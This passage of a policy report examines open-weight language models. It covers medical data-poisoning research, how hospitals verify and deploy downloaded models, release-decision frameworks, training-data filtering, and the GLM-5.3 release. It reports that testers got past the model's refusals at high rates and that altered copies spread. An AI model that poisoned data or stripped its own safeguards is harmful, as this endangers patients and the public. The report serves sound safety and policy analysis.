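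Han and colleagues recommend this check but warn that nobody has tested it on a large scale. A legitimate change, such as another company compressing or fine-tuning the model, also means the hash no longer matches the developer's. The hospital can then confirm only that it has the file that company published, and must either trust the company or make the changes itself.

The check cannot reveal a fault that was in the original. Alber and colleagues studied false medical information in training data, the text from which models learn. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team worked, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of this data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical answers. The usual public tests of medical models did not detect the corruption. In a dataset of a trillion words or word pieces, 0.001% would be ten million, and anyone looking for the falsehoods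 would have to search the whole dataset.

| Kind of model | Who could find altered weights | Who could find corrupted training data |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The company | The company |
| Open-weight | Anyone who compares the copy with the original | The developer |
| Fully open | Anyone who compares the copy with the original | Anyone who searches the data and knows what to look for |

Customers of a closed model cannot check its weights, but they have less need to because they do not get copies from strangers. They still have to trust the company to protect its files.

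Users of any model can notice false answers if they ask the right questions. Alber's team built a screening program that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It works with any model and runs on ordinary computers. In a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, so it would miss 81 of every 1,000 harmful answers. A hospital would also need to know how often it flags correct answers. The team's paper, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), also supports calls for developers to document where their data comes from, which would help hospitals choose a model.

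### Testing on local cases

After a model passes the hash check, the hospital still has to test it on its own patients' records. A downloaded copy makes this simpler because the hospital can use complete records, including their abbreviations and mistakes, without removing names or negotiating a contract. The test should cover only the task the hospital has chosen. Freyer and colleagues point out that a narrow task is easier to validate because the hospital can define a good result in advance.

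The number of test cases matters more than hospitals may realise. If a model makes no serious errors in 21 cases, the median number in the DeepSeek studies, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 13%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. After 300 cases without a serious error, the limit falls to about 1%.

Hospitals usually get some performance figures when they buy a product, though these can be badly wrong, as they were for Epic's sepsis model. A hospital that downloads a model has to produce the figures itself and decide who may see them. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* recommends that hospitals publish their test data, methods and calculations, and that an independent group verify them. Publication would also let other hospitals see what went wrong before they install the same model.

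### Keeping patient data on site

Hospitals most often give privacy as their reason for running a model themselves. In Lv and colleagues' sample, every hospital that disclosed its arrangement ran DeepSeek locally. Bi and colleagues, who tested open models on medical exams, even argue that hosted services "fundamentally conflict" with privacy law and that open models remove the concern entirely. They cite an average cost of $9.77 million for a health care data breach.

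Running an open model on a hospital's own computers has a limited privacy advantage. American and European privacy laws allow a hospital to send records to an outside company under a suitable contract, and hospitals did so long before language models. With a local copy, the hospital doesn't have to trust that company, but it still has to protect the records from intruders and curious staff. Every question to the model may contain a patient's history, and the system may log it. The hospital has to limit who can read these logs, decide when to delete them, and include the model's computers in its ordinary security checks.

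A local model can also send data out if the hospital connects it to other services. For example, a model that searches the web for a rare combination of symptoms may include the patient's age and town in the search. The simplest protection is to block the computer's outgoing connections and keep local copies of the medical references the model needs.

Fine-tuning a model on patient records may also leave personal details in its weights, so the hospital should guard the fine-tuned copy as carefully as it guards the records.

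Smaller hospitals may not be able to afford their own machines. Lv and colleagues note that renting cloud computers costs less at first and makes it easy to add capacity, but can cost more than local machines in the long term. Renting also sends patient records outside the hospital, so the hospital needs the same kind of contract as a customer of a closed model.

### Fixing the version and the task

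A model's answers can change even if the hospital never changes the weights. They also depend on the instructions the hospital gives the model, the program that runs it, the settings for choosing words and any reference library it searches. Updating any of these may alter the advice doctors receive, so the hospital should record them all with the hash and treat a change to any of them as a new version that needs at least a short test.

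Users can also change what the tool does without changing its software. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, imagine a language model that helps general practitioners look for lung cancer in X-rays. One doctor asks it to check for cancer, as its maker intended. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and it answers that too, although nobody has tested it for that use.

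A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can restrict how staff use it more easily than a customer of a general chatbot can. It could replace the empty text box with a form that accepts a patient's notes and produces a draft letter. Doctors would lose some flexibility, and some would probably turn to a public chatbot for other tasks, so the hospital also needs a clear rule about using public chatbots.

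### Watching for errors

Staff will find errors that testing missed, and they need a quick way to report them. A useful report contains the patient's notes, the model's answer, the model version and what the doctor did in response. With a downloaded model, the hospital can rerun the case on the same weights and check whether a new instruction prevents the error.

Reports alone will miss errors that nobody notices, so the hospital can also have doctors regularly reread a random sample of the model's work. If 2% of its letters contain a serious error and doctors reread 50 a month, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one serious error in the first month and a 95% chance within three months. Before starting, the hospital should name someone with the authority to switch the model off and decide how many serious errors would justify it.

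Few of the Chinese hospitals described anything like this. The review of the top 100 hospitals names Fudan University Children's Hospital as one that monitored its model's support for clinical decisions, but the hospital gave no details. Only five hospitals reported any measures to control risk, and only one of these stated that the physician was ultimately accountable.

### Planning updates

A fixed version gradually goes out of date. Doctors may stop recommending a drug while the model continues to suggest it. Toma and colleagues gave the example of a new virus, saying it was unclear how to update a model's knowledge without costly retraining. A hospital can partly solve this problem by having the model look up current guidelines before it answers. But Han and colleagues caution that such a system can retrieve different material when someone rephrases the question, and that its answers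 will be outdated if its sources are.

When a newer model appears, the hospital can run it beside the old one for a few weeks and show staff only the old one's answers. Doctors then compare the two sets of answers, especially on cases that went wrong before. A higher average score is not enough to justify switching, because further training can introduce new faults. If the new model causes trouble after the switch, the hospital can go back to the old model file within minutes.

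A hospital that runs an open model can choose when to update it. This is an advantage over a hosted service, but it also lets a busy hospital postpone updates indefinitely. A scheduled review, perhaps every six months, would require someone to check for newer versions and for reported faults in the current one.

### Who answers for a downloaded model

In the European Union, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Whoever gives a general model that purpose and offers it under their own name is therefore responsible for it as a medical device. This is usually not the company that trained the model.

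Freyer and colleagues describe an extreme case, a blood pressure app with more than five million downloads and an "AI Doctor" that ran on the closed model GPT-4. When they told it about breathlessness and chest pain after a long flight, possible signs of a blood clot in the lungs, it suggested jet lag. They conclude that the app qualifies as a medical device because of the purpose its maker claimed. OpenAI supplied the model, but the app's maker presented it as a doctor, so the same reasoning applies to a company or hospital that downloads a model and does the same.

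The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without the usual certification. The hospital must have a quality management system, justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and review its experience with the device. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity. This last condition is a problem for the consortium that Toma and colleagues proposed. Hospitals can share an ordinary base model, but a hospital that passes its finished diagnostic tool to another may need to have it certified, as any manufacturer would.

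A manufacturer that does seek certification must define the intended use and likely misuse, reduce the risks and keep monitoring them after release. Onitiu and colleagues argue that language models fit this sequence badly, because users can change the purpose with every question. They want manufacturers to define the intended use by starting with who will use the tool and how it could go wrong. A hospital that builds its own tool could do the same by watching how doctors use a trial version before writing the rules.

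The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk and adds duties for them. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The hospital using the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, keep logs and report serious incidents. Anyone who gives a general model a high-risk purpose becomes the provider, so a hospital can have both sets of duties. The Act exempts developers of many open models from some documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover high-risk systems built from them.

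American law generally exempts software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it avoids analysing medical images or signals and lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. Publishing the weights does little to help a tool qualify, because doctors cannot tell from them why the model recommended a drug. A summary of the relevant guideline, with a reference the doctor can check, helps much more. The exemption does not cover chatbots that advise patients.

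Wang and Zhou expect that in China, hospitals and doctors will be liable for a misdiagnosis made with a locally installed DeepSeek model more often than the model's maker will. Hospitals elsewhere that download a model should assume the same until their lawyers advise otherwise.

### How a defect notice would reach users

When a manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault in a device, it has to warn its customers. In Europe it sends them a field safety notice, and in the United States it may issue a recall. Both systems work because the manufacturer or its distributors know who bought the device, whereas the developer of a downloaded model has no list of who is using it.

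| How the hospital gets the tool | Who answers for it as a device | Who must warn the hospital of a defect |
|---|---|---|
| It buys a certified diagnostic product built on an open model | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| It downloads a model and builds a diagnostic tool for its own patients | The hospital | Nobody |
| It downloads a model to draft routine letters | Usually nobody, because the tool is not a device | Nobody |

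Even a hospital that buys a certified product depends on others to pass on warnings about the model inside it. Suppose a university finds that an open model recommends a dangerous dose for children. The developer adds a warning to the model's web page and publishes a corrected version. A company that fine-tuned the old version has to notice the warning, check whether its own model has the same fault, and tell the manufacturer that built a product on it. The manufacturer has to repeat the test and write to its hospitals. If any of them misses the warning, the hospital keeps using the faulty model.

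A hospital that built its own tool must itself watch for safety warnings about the model. It should keep a list of every model it runs, including those inside products it has bought, recording each model's original developer, version and hash, and who checks for notices. Developers could offer a mailing list for safety warnings, separate from their product news. Regulators could require manufacturers to name the open model inside each product, so that a hospital that hears about a fault can find out the same day whether it is affected.

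## How to choose a form of release

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses track of the people it might need to warn. But there are several options between full publication and a hosted service, and a developer can use them one after another.

| Form of release | What outsiders can examine | What attackers gain | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The weights, plus the data and code if the developer includes them | A permanent copy without filters or monitoring | No |
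| Staged release | More at each stage | Little at first, but as much as with full publication once the weights are out | Only until the weights are out |
| Structured access | Weights, internal records or an unfiltered model, for vetted people only | Little, unless someone leaks the material | Mostly |
| Hosted service | The model's answers | Use of the model until the provider notices | Yes |
| Safety tools or data only | The tools, test questions or lists of faults | Some knowledge of how the defences work | No, but there is less to misuse |

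Structured access can allow deeper scrutiny than any download, as it did for METR inside Anthropic, but the company chooses the few people who get it. Tse and colleagues describe a looser version in which approved users download the weights, but one careless or dishonest user could then make the weights public.

A staged release protects people only if the developer is prepared to stop it. If the developer would publish the weights after two weeks whatever the testers found, the stages only give defenders two weeks' notice. The developer should therefore write down in advance which results would delay the next stage.

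Publishing only safety tools or data helps attackers least. Examples include OpenAI's detector for text generated by GPT-2 and a list of software flaws that a model has found. Outsiders can check and reuse this material, but they can't find faults in a model they can't access, so this option works best alongside a hosted service.

Some developers also forbid harmful uses in the licence. Such terms are hard to enforce, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. People allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

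### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a procedure for choosing among these options, in which Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider a release along four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people use the model, and under what rules and supervision | Anyone can use it anywhere, with no supervision |
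| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once, and well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do that a harmful act requires | Attackers can increase it with further training |
| Societal resilience | How well people can withstand the harm and recover | Defenders get the model too |

The danger a release creates depends on the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. A release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what people can absorb, which depends on societal resilience. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year might therefore be acceptable next year if software companies have fixed their products by then.

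The same reasoning leads Tse and colleagues to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers with unrestricted use of a model would succeed 1,000 times a year, and that a provider's filters and account closures would stop 90% of those attacks. If society can absorb 200 successful attacks a year, the developer can host the model, because only 100 would succeed, but cannot publish it. An open model would have to be much less useful to attackers to stay within the limit. Developers can also judge a hosted model as customers will use it, but for an open model they have to judge the most dangerous version that somebody could make from it.

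Tse and colleagues accept that the thresholds for open models could rise over time if outsiders prove good at finding threats. They don't say how much evidence this would take.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and keep collecting reports of harm |
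| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra protections | Release in stages, admit vetted researchers, or host the model while evaluating publication |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome that the developer has ruled out in advance | Suspend or postpone the release |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Many of the protections that make a yellow model tolerable, such as checking who the users are and filtering their questions, stop working once the weights are released. A cautious developer would therefore withhold a yellow model's weights until new evidence moved it into the green zone. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are released, the only option left is to help potential victims protect themselves.

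The framework has no numerical limits and relies on an overall judgement of the four dimensions. The red lines for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers are in a companion document. Developers would classify their own models, and they have a reason to prefer green. Tse and colleagues recommend outside audits for models more capable than the best closed ones, but the framework does not require developers to accept the auditor's conclusion.

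### A radiology model and a frontier model

Suppose a university hospital has trained a model with three billion weights to draft reports on chest X-rays, and a company has trained a general-purpose model that is better than any published one at breaking into computer networks. Both want to publish their models' weights.

| | Radiology model | Frontier general model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Hospitals, and perhaps clinics with no radiologist to check the draft | Almost anything, including attack programs such as ARTEX |
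| Threat source | Mainly careless users | Everyone from novices with an altered copy to state-backed teams |
| Enabling capability | Describes X-rays and adds nothing to hacking or biology | Completes attacks that earlier open models could not |
| Societal resilience | Radiologists can reread the images | Software companies may need months to repair their products |
| Zone | Green | Yellow or red, depending on worst-case tests |

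The hospital should publish its model. Tse and colleagues intend the framework only for models near the frontier and don't want to burden the rest, so the hospital hardly needs it. Publishing would give attackers almost nothing and would let other hospitals test the model on their own patients and adapt it to their own scanners.

A green classification means only that misuse is unlikely. The draft reports may still contain errors that hurt patients, and medical device law may apply to whoever uses the model for diagnosis. Before publication, the hospital should check whether anyone can extract patients' details from the weights. It should publish the model's error rates for each type of scanner and group of patients, and offer a mailing list for warnings. It probably can't publish the X-rays, but it can describe where they came from and how it chose them.

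The company must first run a worst-case test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and estimate the marginal risk. If an altered copy of the model crosses a red line, the company should withhold the weights. It might still offer a hosted version, because a hosted model can be more capable than an open one before it becomes too dangerous.

If the model is yellow, the company could first give security teams access and then open a filtered service. It would announce at the start what has to happen before it publishes the weights. For example, software makers would have to repair most of the serious flaws that the security teams found, and an outside group would have to repeat the worst-case test. The company might add that it will publish once a rival has released an equally capable model. That condition also needs an absolute limit, or each company could justify its release by pointing to the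 previous one.

### Protections that go out with the weights

A developer can move a model towards the green zone by making its weights less useful to attackers. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and for some of them filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data. They used a list of terms to flag documents, then a small language model to decide which of those to remove, so that harmless biology could stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

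To simulate an attack, the team then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, about the length of 2,000 novels. This was more than ten times as much as models that developers had tried to protect after training could withstand, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a question or by a search tool. A filtered model connected to the web is therefore less safe than the fine-tuning results suggest.

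The experiment also used small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and a larger model might work out more of what the filter removed. A medical developer would need to check that the filter had not weakened its model's answers about infectious diseases.

Filtering seems to do less against hacking. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from its October model's training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. The new model therefore still gained 48 points over the old one, instead of 57.5, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase.

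This is probably because hacking depends less on particular facts than biology does. A model that is good at reading code, finding mistakes in it and trying again can do much of what a hacker does without having read about hacking. Moonshot's figures are also for the model as published, and attackers could regain some of the lost points by training their copies further.

Other protections are weaker or less mature.

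- Some developers try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best of them.
- Developers can concentrate dangerous abilities in separate parts of a model and leave those parts out of the download. Researchers have shown this only in small models.
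- A developer can publish a guard model, which screens questions and answers, alongside the main one. Attackers will leave it out, but it helps a hospital that wants to prevent accidents.
- Encryption or special chips could stop a downloaded model from running without authorisation. Nobody has demonstrated this for a frontier model.

Testing these protections is difficult too. Tse and colleagues warn that current methods can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and that the difference between a model's behavior with and without safeguards is greater in larger models. A developer that relies on a built-in protection should invite outsiders to try to break it before the model is published.

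### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 tested many of these ideas on a frontier model. *GLM-5.3*, the company's own description of the model, states that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" late in training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find weaknesses by letting it practise in controlled environments.

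GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Filtering the base model's training text would not have been enough on its own, because the new skill came from practice during that further training. A test of GLM-5.2 without such practice would also have underestimated what a well-equipped attacker could make from that model.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and first let selected security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access through its hosted service and, after two weeks, published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at hacking.

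Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 weaknesses in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Wagner is not a neutral observer, since his organisation later wrote the framework with Z.ai, but the delay did set a precedent. Judging what the delay achieved would require knowing how many of the weaknesses the projects had repaired before the weights came out.

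Several groups have since tested the model. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give Z.ai's own results. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares Anthropic's results with those of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) covers a test by the security firm Irregular.

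| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai, August | Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI, September | ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| Anthropic, September | ExploitBench, complete attacks only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
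| Anthropic, September | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Irregular, October | Attacks with many stages | 3 of 13 completed at least once | Best result from an open model that Irregular had tested |

These results differ partly because Anthropic and CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which was five months old, and found differences small enough to be due to chance. CAISI used the best American models and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Both organisations tested the American models with their safeguards off. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

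Anthropic also tested what GLM-5.3 could do with a person guiding it. A researcher had the model look for flaws in a popular web browser for a day, and spent less than an hour of their own time on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

The sharpest criticism of GLM-5.3 concerned its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team got past the model's refusals in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk points out that users can't apply the two most successful techniques when a provider controls the service, so part of the difference comes from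 the form of release rather than poor safety training. People posted altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious people can do, and acknowledge that defenders can use the model too. For comparison, they report that vetted users of Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software while the public had no access to the model. Z.ai's partners had a two-week head start.

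Z.ai does not appear to have answered Anthropic directly, but in the November framework it presents its handling of GLM-5.3 as an example of how to use staged release. The example supports the claim that a developer can give defenders early access, but it does not show that the model belonged in the green zone when the weights came out. Since the safeguards were easy to remove, the two weeks of safety work probably did little to limit misuse of downloaded copies.

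The researcher Nathan Lambert replied to Anthropic that by 6 October nobody had publicly linked the model to a serious attack, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is a fair response to predictions of immediate disaster, but it covers less than six weeks, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker ran on private machines. The FBI's November alert listed GLM among the options for ARTEX users.

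### What each side wants

The political argument began a month before GLM-5.3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces it to Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models and alarmed Silicon Valley. Reports followed that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 250 organisations eventually signed. The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give researchers and start-ups more computing power. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that many teams can find and repair more faults than one company can, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders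 cannot inspect. They also admit that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published and that altered versions are hard to trace.

The letter contains no measurements. Its example of defenders who need good models is cybersecurity, and Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports that example. The claim about fixes is weaker, because users of an open model have to install each fix themselves.

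Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered three days later in a post published by the company. He denied ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals and would only protect American AI companies from competition. He instead asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. He also wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

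Amodei agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. He thought tests before release should settle such questions, but tests mainly measure what a model can do. Somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable and estimate how many people would use the model for attack or defence.

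Every party to this argument has something to gain.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Wants more open American models | Sells the processors that people need to run them |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed the letter | Rent out computers on which customers run models |
| Meta | Signed the letter | Publishes Llama and earns its money mainly from advertising |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed the letter | Sell closed models, and also publish smaller open ones |
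| Anthropic | Wants compulsory tests for capable models | Sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones |
| Z.ai | Publishes weights after a short delay | Sells hosted access and has shares listed in Hong Kong |

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, although Google and OpenAI depend on closed models too. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as allies on the issue. It also reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, was concerned that safety rules could end up protecting the largest companies. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, signed the letter as well. KrASIA's business coverage of Z.ai describes how the company promoted GLM-5.3 for both coding and cyber defence. These interests don't make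 anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to CAISI's results than to Z.ai's or Anthropic's.

Some people want even frontier models to be open for reasons largely unrelated to finding or fixing faults. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models. Safety tests cannot measure this benefit, but customers saw that it was real when a government order took Fable 5 away within hours. Publishing a model after a delay of some months would preserve more of the benefit than never publishing it.

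Özcan and colleagues, who work at a think tank in Brussels, would let developers openly release a capable model only with credible evidence that its risks are manageable. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

The main disagreement is therefore over who bears the burden of proof. The signatories of the July letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden on those who would restrict a release. Özcan and colleagues put it on the developer. Governments that wait for proof of harm will get it only after the weights are public. But if developers have to prove safety, a cautious regulator may never accept any test as sufficient, and only companies with closed models could then offer the most capable ones.

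A sensible compromise is to make the burden of proof depend on the model. A developer whose model is well below existing open ones should only have to prove that it is. If the model would be the strongest yet published in a dangerous field, the developer should show that an altered copy stays below a limit set in advance. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend light checks for models well below the frontier and the most intensive checks for any that exceed it.

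### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans publishing model weights as such. The EU has the more detailed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence can skip most of the documentation, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

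This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and to warn users about the risks, because they can hardly monitor downloaded copies.

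Someone who changes a model substantially can become its provider under the same rules. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A hospital that fine-tunes a large model on its discharge letters would use far less.

The United States has no federal law on open release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress as of 4 December, none of which has passed. Lawfare reports that a presidential order from June lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine leading models before release. Developers of open models can take part, and they have more reason to than developers of closed ones, because the examination is the last chance to prevent harm from the weights.

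State laws go further. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller company could publish a very capable model without these duties. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

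These laws mostly govern what developers do and disclose, and have little power over a model that is already public. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but the developer of an open model could take down only its own download page, not copies others had already downloaded.
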